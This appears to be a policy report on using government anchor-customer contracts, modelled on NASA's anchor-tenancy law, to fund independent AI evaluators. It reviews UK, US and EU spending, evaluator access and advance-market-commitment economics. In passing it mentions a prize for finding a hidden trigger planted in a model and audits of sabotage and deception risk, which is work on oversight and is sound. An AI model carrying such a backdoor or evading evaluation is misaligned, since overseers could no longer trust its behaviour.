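# Government anchor-customer contracts as a way to build an AI assurance industry

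## What AI assurance is and what an anchor customer would buy

AI assurance means testing, auditing and verifying AI systems, or the organisations that build them, so that other people can rely on claims about them. Independent evaluators, which test AI systems they neither build nor sell, do part of this work. They have few paying customers, and many of those are the companies they test. One remedy, borrowed from the space industry, is for a government to act as an anchor customer, a buyer that commits in advance to enough purchases to make a new supplier viable and expects other customers to follow. The government would pay evaluators a fixed sum for each milestone they demonstrate, then buy evaluations in volume.

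AI assurance is needed because a developer knows far more about its own model than anyone who buys, insures or regulates it. A hospital choosing a model, or a regulator reading a developer's safety report, usually cannot tell under what conditions the developer ran its tests, or whether it softened or left out bad results. Publishing more would only partly help, because much of the relevant detail is confidential for good reason and takes an expert to interpret, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

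Outside experts need access to AI systems to check them. Most can only send prompts to the finished model and read the replies, as any user can. A few get more access. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and in 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But developers take part voluntarily, mostly under confidential one-off contracts, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator hoping to see the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently.

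The specialised AI assurance workforce probably amounts to a few hundred people. Assurance providers' money today comes from philanthropy and from the developers themselves. The best-known groups can raise large sums. METR, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But a field that depends on fundraising grows only as fast as its backers' interest does.

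An evaluator that sends its questions to a developer's server reveals them to the developer, while a developer that hands over its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, risks losing its main asset. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) faced both problems when it tested a small Google model in the summer of 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the test ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed section of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. This kept the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI. The chipmaker NVIDIA measured the extra computing at under 5%. The expense came from legal agreements and code review, and AVERI had to accept some of Google's code without inspecting it. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. AVERI also took no payment,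 because its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable models, although it accepts credits for using their systems. The test shows that an evaluator and a developer can agree on terms for access, but it remains unclear who would pay if such tests became routine.

### Four things a buyer could pay for

"Assurance" covers several products that call for different skills and different access, and a government would have to decide which of them it wants.

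Testing a model means measuring what it can do, or what it tends to do, such as whether it helps a user who asks for dangerous instructions. Each result applies to one version of the model at one moment. Developers change their systems often, and Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Buyers who rely on the results therefore have to test again, which gives suppliers repeat business and makes model testing the easiest product to buy in volume.

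Auditing a company's practices covers much more, including its security, its decisions about whether a model is safe enough, and the systems it uses only in-house. The auditor reads internal records and interviews staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "verification" to mean confirming a specific claim, "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing a property, and "frontier AI audit" to mean doing both with deep access to non-public information. The paper grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels", from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. It places METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level, and describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. A government therefore cannot order a top-level audit today, but it could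 offer money for working out how to do one.

Certification against a standard gives a buyer a pass or fail result they can use without understanding the test, but there must first be a standard. Conventional information security has well-established standards, and some leading developers already hire outside auditors to check that they meet them. Standards for the risks specific to advanced AI are new and still changing, so a certificate issued this year might provide little assurance.

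An anchor customer could also buy testing tools, such as the enclave software in the AVERI test or programs that help a researcher see how a model reaches its answers. A toolmaker can sell to developers without judging them, which removes most of the conflict of interest. But tools provide little assurance on their own, since somebody still has to use them and report the results honestly. A government could therefore spend its budget on tools and help build a healthy software industry without gaining any independent evaluators.

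### Ways of paying

Economists divide funding for innovation into push and pull. Push funding pays for effort in advance, as a research grant does. Pull funding pays for results. Rehse, Valet and Walter argue in *Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024) that pull funding has advantages, including that the funder pays only when somebody succeeds and that the technical risk falls on the firms, which know their own abilities best. But those firms must finance themselves until they are paid. Delaney notes in the essay *AI safety prizes* (2026) that would-be innovators may be too poor or too cautious to do this, and suggests combining push and pull funding.

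The government also has to choose who pays if the work costs more than expected. Suppose an evaluator expects a test of a model's biological knowledge to cost $1 million, and it costs $1.4 million. Under a fixed-price contract at $1.1 million, the government still pays $1.1 million and the evaluator loses $300,000. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the supplier's allowed costs and adds a fee, so it pays the whole $1.4 million plus the fee. A fixed price gives a supplier a strong reason to control its costs, but it can also bankrupt a young firm or tempt it to skimp on work the buyer cannot see.

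Milestone payments ease the financing problem by splitting the job into steps. The buyer fixes a sum for each step in advance and pays it only when the supplier passes an acceptance test, so the arrangement depends mostly on that test. For a cargo spacecraft, the test is fairly simple: whether the cargo arrives. The result of an AI evaluation is harder to judge. An evaluator that reports no dangerous behaviour may have searched well and found a safe model, or searched badly and missed an unsafe one, and the two reports can look the same.

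US agencies sometimes pay for milestones through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. NASA's version is the Space Act Agreement. GAO (2026), the auditing arm of Congress, reported that in 2026 NASA planned to award one or more of these agreements to companies maturing their designs for commercial space stations. The government becomes an anchor customer only if it also promises to purchase, because an agency can pay for a design and then buy nothing. For cargo deliveries to the International Space Station, NASA both paid for milestones and promised to buy a commercial service instead of building its own system, according to the Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry body.

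### The anchor customer in US space law

Congress defined the idea in law in 1992 as "anchor tenancy", a term borrowed from the large shop whose lease makes a shopping centre worth building. Under the definition, which NASA's *Definitions* page reproduces, the government agrees to buy "sufficient quantities" of a commercial space product or service that it needs for its own missions "so that a commercial venture is made viable". The definition was originally in 15 U.S.C. 5802, which Congress repealed in 2010 when it gathered the space laws into a new title (U.S. Code, *Secs. 5802, 5803*, 2021). It is now in 51 U.S.C. 50501.

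The conditions are in the next section but one, 51 U.S.C. 50503, the U.S. Code's *Anchor tenancy and termination liability*. The head of NASA, or of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, may sign a multi-year anchor contract only after determining six things:

1. The product or service meets the agency's mission requirements.
2. Buying it commercially is cost effective.
3. The agency is buying it through competition.
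4. The agency has specifically identified existing or potential customers outside the US government.
5. The venture can survive in the long term without a continuing government market or other government support that it never repays.
6. Private capital is at risk in the venture.

The contract can last at most ten years, and the price must be firm and fixed. The contract may also provide for termination liability, a payment the government owes if it cancels for its own convenience. The parties agree on a payment schedule beforehand, and the total may not exceed what the government would have paid if it had kept buying. If a government ordered forty evaluations and cancelled after ten, it would owe at most the price of the remaining thirty. A supplier that fails to perform, or looks certain to fail, can lose the contract without any such payment. For a small firm deciding whether to hire, the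 termination clause may be worth as much as the order itself, because the firm would be compensated if the government changed its mind.

Congress was wary of anchor contracts. An appropriations law for 1992 barred NASA from agreements of more than a year whose main effect was to guarantee a customer base for new commercial space products, unless an appropriations act named the product or the agreement. Congress soon gave limited permission under the conditions above, but NASA's purchasing rules kept listing the older ban until 2012. Even the corrected rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Commercial Acquisition; Anchor Tenancy* (2012), allows NASA to sign an anchor contract only if Congress has passed an appropriation that authorises a multi-year deal and specifies what NASA will buy.

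This authority does not cover AI, so a department that wanted to buy evaluations on similar terms would have to find its legal power elsewhere. The six conditions are still a good test for any such scheme because they distinguish a temporary anchor from a permanent subsidy. Under the definition, government purchases make the venture viable, and the fifth condition requires the venture to survive after those purchases end. A scheme that only creates a contractor dependent on government purchases would therefore fail the test.

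Some of the conditions look easy for AI evaluation to meet. There is a mission need, since governments are starting to use advanced models for defence, and Khlaaf, in remarks that the AI Now Institute published, called independent assessment of suppliers' claims a long-standing core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. Cost effectiveness is less certain. The natural comparison is with a government's own testers, and by law it includes the government's labour and overheads as well as risk, reliability and schedule. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. If it can run a given test more cheaply and at least as well, buying that test from a private firm fails the condition. Competition may also be limited, because evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research works mainly on deception and SecureBio on biological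 risk, so a tender for one kind of test might draw a single serious bid.

The fourth condition, on outside customers, is the most problematic. Its wording is lenient, since "potential" customers count and nobody need have signed anything. But the obvious customers for model evaluations are the companies that build the models. If the industry moves from government contracts to contracts with developers, the result is "auditee pays", the arrangement in which an organisation chooses and pays its own assessor. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will create such customers by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. A supplier could cite that requirement to satisfy the fourth condition, but could lose its independence by taking the work. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, has suggested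 pooled industry funding, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", as MINT Research reported. Brundage and colleagues also list insurers, regulator-run funds, and business users in high-stakes sectors as possible payers, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence on how well any of them works.

The condition that private capital be at risk is also awkward, because most specialised evaluators are non-profits. Donors' money is private, and they can lose it if the organisation fails, but they expect no return and so lack an investor's reason to ask whether other customers will ever appear. If the condition is meant to bring in someone who will ask that question, philanthropic funding fits its wording better than its purpose.

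### Earlier proposals to pay for AI safety results

Several writers have proposed that governments or donors pay for AI safety by results. Their proposals overlap with an anchor contract without being one.

The proposal closest in spirit is *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. It argued that firms were holding back from assurance technology because they could not foresee regulation, could not tell which products customers would want, and faced weak demand in the meantime. It asked the government to put an initial £50 million, matched by private donors, into pull mechanisms, in which it included prizes, milestone payments and advance market commitments (binding promises, made before a product exists, to buy or subsidise it if it meets a set specification). A further £10 million in seed grants, a push mechanism,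 would support earlier-stage work. The briefing's worked example was a £10 million prize for techniques that let a developer or an outside auditor prove facts about a model without exposing private information.

That prize would buy a tool once. The briefing contains no commitment to purchase evaluations year after year, and it leaves the choice among pull mechanisms to a later study. For lasting demand, it relies on a three-year roadmap towards mandatory standards, which would require companies to buy assurance whether or not the government did. The roadmap is the part most relevant to an anchor contract because it offers a reason to expect customers after the public money stops, which prizes alone do not. The conflict of interest would remain, however, because those customers would again include the developers.

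The German proposal would pay AI developers instead. Rehse, Valet and Walter, writing for the economic research institute ZEW, wanted the EU to set safety milestones for generative AI models, such as a given level of factual accuracy, and reward the developer whose model reached each one first. Evaluators would serve only as referees, attacking the models and confirming failures. The EU body running the scheme would presumably have to pay them for this, which would make it a customer for assurance to that extent, but the brief includes no guaranteed amount of work for evaluators.

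The ZEW economists' proposal includes a method for setting the size of a milestone payment, which any anchor contract would need. The organisers would ask a random sample of registered developers for the smallest reward that would persuade them to compete, and how much they would pay for graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. Each developer could then buy processors at the price named by another respondent with a similar minimum reward. A developer that exaggerated its minimum would be matched with companies whose plans really do cost more. Those companies probably value processors more, so the developer would be offered a price too high to be worth paying. In theory, this makes honesty the better strategy. The economists concede that respondents might misunderstand the scheme or collude to push rewards up. Collusion would presumably be easier among a handful of specialised evaluators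 than among AI developers at large.

Delaney, writing mainly for philanthropists, argues for prizes. A prize suits a problem when nobody can predict who will solve it, when a valid solution is easy to check, and when publicity adds to the incentive. If the target is badly worded, people may meet it without solving the intended problem. Prizes also discourage rivals from sharing early results. By these criteria, Delaney rates devices for verifying how a data centre uses its chips as the most promising subject. Delaney is pessimistic about writing detailed technical criteria for alignment (making a model's aims match its developer's intentions) and thinks policy work is probably a poor fit. Delaney also suggests something close to an anchor purchase, an advance commitment to buy a set number of devices that would let data centres run models but not train new ones.

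Evaluation services fit the prize criteria badly. A buyer can often name the competent suppliers beforehand and needs the work repeated at each release, whereas a prize pays one winner and then ends. The quality of an audit is also hard to check, for the same reasons that policy work is hard to judge. One of Delaney's examples points to a way around this acceptance-test problem. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel planted a hidden trigger in a model and offered $50,000 in prizes for identifying it. A government could similarly plant known flaws in a model and make the milestone payment only to prospective suppliers that find them. This would test how well evaluators find the flaws somebody thought to plant, but not how they behave when the model belongs to a paying client.

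No government anchor contract for AI evaluation is publicly known, but most evaluation contracts are confidential, so one may exist. In publicly known cases, governments either test models through their own institutes, as Britain and the United States have done before some releases, or require developers to hire an auditor, as Illinois does. Government testing builds skill within government, and the Illinois law leaves the developer as the customer. Neither approach commits public money in advance to buying a private evaluator's services.

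## Surveys and spending records: who buys AI evaluation now

British government figures suggest that AI assurance is already a sizeable industry, but only a small part of it is independent evaluation. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in). The industry's size raises the question of whether it needs an anchor customer.

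### Who the 524 firms are

The largest group is AI developers, with 225 firms. Another 182 are diversified firms, for which assurance is one of several lines of business, and 33 are companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. Only 84, or 16%, are specialised companies with assurance as part of their core offering. DSIT attributes £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion to these specialists and describes most of them as small or medium-sized businesses, many with only a handful of staff.

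DSIT suggests that developers dominate because they can see how their models work and outsiders mostly cannot. A developer could independently test a rival's system, but not its own.

Even the 84 specialists include firms that do not test AI systems. DSIT sorts the industry's products into two groups. One covers advice, training and help with procedures, and the other covers technical tools for assessing AI systems. A firm that trains a bank's staff to manage AI risks is therefore counted in the same way as one that tests the bank's model. DSIT does not report how many firms carry out independent tests, or how its economists separated a developer's assurance work from the rest of its business.

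The count also excludes non-profits, universities and research organisations, on the grounds that they do not provide commercial services. Most specialised evaluators of advanced AI are non-profits, so the figures omit much of the industry that an anchor contract is meant to build.

The UK government's later *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives a different number from the same research, 161 UK-based assurance firms. Presumably most of the other 363 are foreign companies that sell in Britain. In the roadmap's foreword, Feryal Clark, the responsible minister, acknowledged that third-party firms make up "a relatively small portion" of the market.

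The number of specialists seems to be growing. An official study in 2023 found only 17, so 84 would be a fivefold rise in about two years. The two numbers come from separate studies, so some of the increase may be due to a difference in method.

### What the £18.8 billion projection assumes

Frontier Economics, the consultancy that produced the estimates for DSIT, calculated in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many current barriers remained. Less than a year later, the government's roadmap put the 2035 figure at over £18.8 billion, "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed".

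The lower projection requires growth of about 18% a year for eleven years from £1.01 billion in 2024, and the higher one about 30%. The roadmap does not show how the government arrived at £18.8 billion. The condition attached to that figure covers companies' use of AI, but not whether they pay anyone to check it. DSIT had earlier called assurance a "derivative product", meaning that more AI use should bring more assurance. That is plausible, but a company that uses more AI could also do more of the checking itself, or skip it.

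For comparison, DSIT valued Britain's mature cybersecurity assurance industry at nearly £4 billion. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the gross value added of the entire British AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024. The projection would therefore make AI assurance alone more than 50% larger in 2035 than the whole AI sector was in 2024. Growth on that scale is possible, since the sector's value added had doubled in a year. But other forecasts differ widely. The Social Market Foundation suggested in a 2024 press release that a thriving assurance industry could bring Britain over £18 billion a year by 2030, five years sooner than the government's figure.

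None of these projections separates out spending on independent evaluators, so they are little help in deciding how large an anchor contract should be. The same is true of DSIT's estimate that possible spending on assurance exceeds current turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, and a young firm seeking a loan could not offer a lender "possible" spending in place of an actual order.

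### Why customers hold back

DSIT's report also drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Almost all had heard of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations. The published results do not show how many of the companies had paid an outside assessor, or how much they would pay.

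The specialised firms' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where outside checks are already routine. DSIT found that most users buy assurance to protect their reputation. This gives them more reason to want a reassuring certificate than a thorough test.

*Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, a paper from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and campaign groups, describes demand for independent assurance as "currently low". It attributes this to the immaturity of the field, including unclear regulatory expectations and limited awareness. The service customers request least is monitoring after a system goes into use. That is discouraging for providers who want repeat business, because monitoring would recur most often.

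The fuller study, Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, identifies regulation, liability and market expectations as the reasons organisations buy assurance. It also predicts that demand will grow as assurers improve. This creates a circular problem, because assurers need paying customers to fund the improvements that customers are waiting for. British buyers have good reason to be cautious, since DSIT found no established way to check whether assurance products work. DSIT also cited World Privacy Forum research in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics.

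An anchor customer could help with this problem by paying for quality before private buyers do. But demand may be low simply because many companies do not think outside assurance is worth its price. The Partnership on AI holds that demand falls short of assurance's value, but some of the people it consulted would gain from more demand. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl 2026) mentions that the head of distribution at Armilla, which sells AI insurance, took part in the workshop behind the study. That does not make the study wrong, but nobody has yet tested its central claim by, for example, offering companies evaluations at different prices and recording how many bought them.

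### Defence and security as a test case

Government departments are potential buyers too, and their behaviour is some of the best evidence on whether public-sector demand for outside testing exists. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, conducted between August and October 2025. The researchers work at the Alan Turing Institute, and a centre at Imperial College London supported the study. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common a view is, but they show how particular organisations decide whether to buy.

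Intelligence agencies mostly evaluate AI themselves. They adopted it early, when there was little outside market to buy from, and had the skills to build their own processes. They now use outside tools only for some specialised tests. If this pattern is general, the most capable government customers may be the least likely to need private evaluators, and the opportunity to sell to them closes as they build up their own teams.

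The armed forces have less expertise, and several interviewees called third-party suppliers "critical" to them. Police forces have bought outside tests. The National Physical Laboratory assessed live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and subcontracted part of the work to a private company. But police organisations cannot describe sensitive operations to the whole market, so they tend to reuse the few companies that already have security clearance. A government that wanted to build a broad industry through such contracts would have to pay for more firms to get clearance, or buy the less sensitive tests first.

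Some interviewees thought outside testing was cheaper than building government facilities, at least in the short term. Others preferred in-house checks, which one described as "free resources". In-house checks use paid staff time, but a manager whose budget already covers those staff sees only the outside firm's invoice. An anchor contract funded from a central budget would remove this bias toward in-house checks.

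Karner and colleagues found that short contracts and uncertain funding discourage firms from offering assurance, because they cannot tell whether a project will continue after its pilot. A multi-year commitment would address this. But the researchers also found that suppliers concentrate on frontier AI, while defence and security bodies need to check a much wider range of systems. An anchor contract for frontier evaluations would do little for those buyers, so they might not become the follow-on customers the government hoped for.

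One interviewee proposed that the government set the criteria and pass marks, contractors test against them, and the government then validate the results using its own testers or another outside firm. This would let the government check the work before paying for it, but it would pay for some tests twice.

### What governments spend on outside evaluation

The UK's AI Security Institute, known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, has bought evaluations from outsiders. Its clearest attempt to do so in bulk was a fund to source tests of dangerous capabilities, which it hoped would "massively increase" the number it could run. According to DSIT's award notice (2025), a small company, Smarter Society, won a £2.3 million contract to administer the fund from October 2024 to March 2025. DSIT had advertised the contract at up to £5.3 million.

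The notice does not specify whether the £2.3 million includes payments to the people who wrote the tests. If it does, the fund spent about 3% of the £66 million the institute now receives a year, and even the advertised maximum would have been only 8%. The notice defines evaluations as programs that assess what a model can do, so the institute was adding to its own stock of tests rather than buying a broader evaluation service, and the supplier gets no repeat business from that.

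Other contracts involve outsiders more directly in testing. In *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, DSIT sought a supplier to help the institute develop and run tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. A separate two-part contract for research and evaluations went to a single supplier, according to Tenderbase (2025), which republishes procurement notices. Some of the sums are modest, such as the £348,959 that RAND Europe, a research institute, received for methods of monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure, according to Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* page.

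The institute has also considered a more permanent arrangement. In *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*, DSIT announced that it intended to create an agreement with several suppliers for research services on frontier AI. This is the nearest British equivalent to an anchor contract, but it may lack the most important part, a guaranteed minimum of orders. Framework agreements usually set the terms on which a department can place orders without requiring it to place any. A place on a framework is therefore worth much less than a guaranteed minimum to a firm deciding whether to hire ten engineers.

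Britain's other support for the field consists mainly of grants:

- The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund totals £5 million, according to the news site DIGIT. The grant notice from DSIT (2025) offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project.
- The AI Assurance Innovation Fund has £11 million for new assurance methods, including ones for highly capable systems. The government announced it in September 2025, and the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) entry still listed the same amount in July 2026.
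- The Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended in March 2025, gave four teams a total of over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI systems for bias.

The £11 million fund is about a fifth of the £50 million in pull funding that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways requested in 2024, and it pays for development instead of results. In its roadmap, the government acknowledged that "market incentives for investment in this area are currently weak", but its main remedies were a code of ethics, a skills framework and, later, professional certification. These could help customers recognise a competent supplier, but they don't create customers. DSIT also hopes to write a tool called AI Management Essentials into government purchasing rules, which would affect every company that sells AI to the state. However, the tool is a self-assessment, so it creates no work for outside evaluators.

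The American record is thinner. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main civilian office that tests advanced models. The think tank IFP has recommended that Congress give it at least $84 million a year, which implies that it gets less now. In February 2025 the data and testing company Scale AI announced that CAISI's predecessor had chosen it as its first approved outside evaluator, so that developers could voluntarily have Scale test their models. Such approval can bring in private customers at almost no cost to the government. But it did not guarantee Scale any work, and the customers it was likely to attract were developers.

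The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has come closer to an anchor purchase. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance in six lots, most of them on a specific danger such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The regulator, not the developer, selects and pays the tester. The need is also continuing, because the office has to check models for as long as it enforces the law. But the office has made no commitment to keep buying once these contracts end.

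The known civilian government purchases of AI evaluation from outside suppliers are each worth a few million pounds or euros. This excludes the Pentagon, which has its own contracts for AI testing. The known purchases may understate total civilian spending, because agencies do not always publish contracts in a form that identifies them as AI evaluation. METR's $71 million in donor commitments is several times larger than any of these purchases.

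### Evaluators' funding and access

METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies, although it uses free model access and computing credits from them. Apollo Research started with philanthropic grants and has since added commercial work for AI companies. *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026), in the newsletter The Business Index, described OpenAI and Anthropic as the customers of a new commercial industry. That description fits some evaluators but not METR. Hardly any prices are public, so there is no reliable way to calculate what share of evaluators' income comes from the companies they test.

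Independent evaluators gained much better access in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI published "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

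These arrangements make deeper evaluations possible, but a government could not secure the same access simply by paying evaluators, because the companies decided whom to admit and on what terms. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, without the legal right of access that bank examiners have. If a government ordered forty evaluations from a firm that no developer would admit, the firm could test only the public version of each model. An anchor contract for deeper evaluations would therefore need a separate source of access, either a law or an agreement that the developers sign before the first order.

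The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. This is overstated, because government institutes have also tested models. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would provide both funding and accreditation, which would mean evaluators' income no longer depended on developers choosing them. A government could route an anchor contract through such a body, much as DSIT used Smarter Society to run its fund.

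### Private purchases that the law requires

Legal duties are the most dependable source of customers to replace the government when an anchor contract ends. A company that must commission an assessment every year will do so even when its budget is tight. The Illinois audit requirement, which takes effect in 2028, is the clearest such duty for frontier developers.

California has so far focused on the suppliers of AI evaluation. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a registry of evaluators. These laws make it easier to find a qualified firm but do not require anyone to hire one. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful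 systems should have to admit embedded evaluators. That requirement would change the market far more than the two laws, because it would give evaluators customers and a right of access.

New York State's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, centres on safety plans and incident reports. An older, narrower New York City law does create paying customers, because it requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. DSIT cited a study by British regulators which found that more British customers were looking to this law and the EU's AI Act when they sought assurance.

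The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. It does not require outside evaluators, but developers that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to using them in many cases. Makers of many systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including hiring software, may check their own compliance. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". A firm that hired staff in 2025 to serve this market now needs other income for about two more years, and an anchor contract could provide it.

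The United States has no federal requirement for AI audits. In June 2026 Rep. Obernolte's office published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which includes a section on audits by independent verification organisations. A law would need to define an adequate audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that evaluations which reliably measure what assessors intend are "notoriously difficult" to construct. If legislators require audits before anyone knows how to do them well, companies will have reason to buy the cheapest audit that complies.

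All these duties would still produce few customers for frontier evaluations, because few companies build frontier models. As an illustration, if ten developers each had to commission four evaluations a year at $1 million apiece, they would spend $40 million a year. That would employ about 130 people at a full cost of $300,000 each, a smaller workforce than today's specialised one. To grow much beyond that size, evaluators would have to charge developers considerably more or find customers among the many companies that use AI.

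### Private purchases that companies choose to make

Voluntary commitments fall between a legal duty and an ordinary purchase. In September 2026 the White House and several of the largest AI companies agreed an accord that calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. For an anchor contract, this means the accord may lead developers to buy more evaluations without increasing demand for good ones.

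Companies that buy or deploy AI could become a larger market because there are so many of them. They already ask software suppliers for evidence of security, often a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. Desai describes a new offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, an AI certification company. It combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. The product fits a purchasing process that companies already follow, and the quarterly retesting gives assessors regular income.

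A business that buys an AI agent to handle customer complaints wants to know whether the agent leaks data or invents refunds. It has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Frontier Economics listed this kind of spillover among the barriers to the market's growth. So private demand may support a healthy industry that tests everyday reliability, while tests for catastrophic risks continue to depend on public money, donors or legal duties. A government would have to decide whether that counts as a successful handover.

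Insurers have a financial reason to care about rare, expensive failures. They could demand an independent evaluation before setting a premium for a company's AI risks, as they do with building inspections. The Partnership on AI expects insurance to increase the use of independent assurers eventually, but concludes that it is "not a ready-made lever". Insurers need trustworthy assessments before they can price the risk, so the assurance industry has to develop first. Insurance would also mainly cover legal liability, which leaves out any harm for which nobody can successfully sue.

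## Economic theory: when a promised purchase creates a supplier

Insurers and many business customers will buy AI assurance only once good evaluators exist, so evaluators have to hire specialists, write tests and build secure facilities before those customers arrive. Economists have studied when a buyer's promise is enough to make a firm take that risk. Most of this theory concerns vaccines, but much of it also applies to AI assurance.

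### Hold-up

Suppose an evaluator must spend $6 million to develop a test that a government would value at $10 million, and that running the test afterwards costs almost nothing. The test is worth developing because its value exceeds its cost by $4 million. But the evaluator cannot recover the money once it is spent, so if the government is the only serious buyer, the evaluator would then rather accept a low price than sell nothing. If the two sides bargain at that point and split the $10 million evenly, the evaluator receives $5 million and loses $1 million. An evaluator that foresees this will not develop the test, and the government will not get a test it wanted. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

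Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built the first formal model of advance market commitments around this problem. All three had helped design the first large commitment, for pneumococcal vaccine. In their model, a firm pays for production capacity and then bargains with a donor that buys vaccine for a poor country. Each unit costs c to produce, the capacity to make it costs κ, and the firm gets a share β of the gains from bargaining, between 0 and 1. It would be efficient to add capacity until the last unit was worth only c + κ, but the firm stops sooner, when the last unit is worth c + κ/β. A firm that gets half the gains therefore treats each dollar of capacity as if it cost two, and a firm whose share is close to zero builds nothing.

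A binding promise removes the problem by settling the price before the firm invests. If the government in the example had signed a contract for $7 million at the start, the evaluator would have made a profit of $1 million and the government would have had a net gain of $3 million.

The promise has to be hard to break. In the model, the donor locks its money in an escrow account that it can use for nothing else. Kremer and colleagues show that if the donor could take the money back, the simplest form of commitment would give the firm no extra reason to invest, because the donor would still regard the money as its own and bargain just as hard to keep it. Giving the firm a right to sue over diverted funds would restore the promise's value. The termination payments in US space law work in a similar way, since the agency has to pay if it cancels. A British framework agreement with no minimum order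 gives the supplier no such protection.

Hold-up is more serious for some suppliers than for others. Kremer and colleagues find that a subsidy of this kind is not worth the donor's money when the firm has little to invest in advance or already has most of the bargaining power. Both exceptions may apply to some AI evaluators. Their main expense is often staff, who can easily find other work, and they can use general testing software for many clients. A government promise matters more for investments with few other buyers, such as a set of classified test questions or an office cleared for secret work. Evaluators with rare skills and deep access to developers' models may also have enough bargaining power to negotiate a good price.

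Developers can hold up evaluators as well. An evaluator might spend months building tests around one developer's systems, and the developer could then withdraw access or demand softer terms. A government's promise to buy the results does not prevent this.

### Expanding supply or inventing something new

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) conclude that the best contract depends on whether the product already exists. AI assurance includes both cases. Evaluators already run standard tests of models' hacking skills, but nobody can yet perform the most demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

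For an existing product, the aim is to make suppliers expand. A fund that pays a subsidy on every unit until the money runs out can fail completely to do this. Suppose a government sets aside $10 million and pays a subsidy of $1 million per evaluation. A lone supplier that can carry out two evaluations a year will collect the whole fund in five years, and if it expanded to ten a year, it would collect the same fund in one. In the model, the unspent money earns interest for whoever eventually receives it, so the supplier loses nothing by waiting and has no reason to grow.

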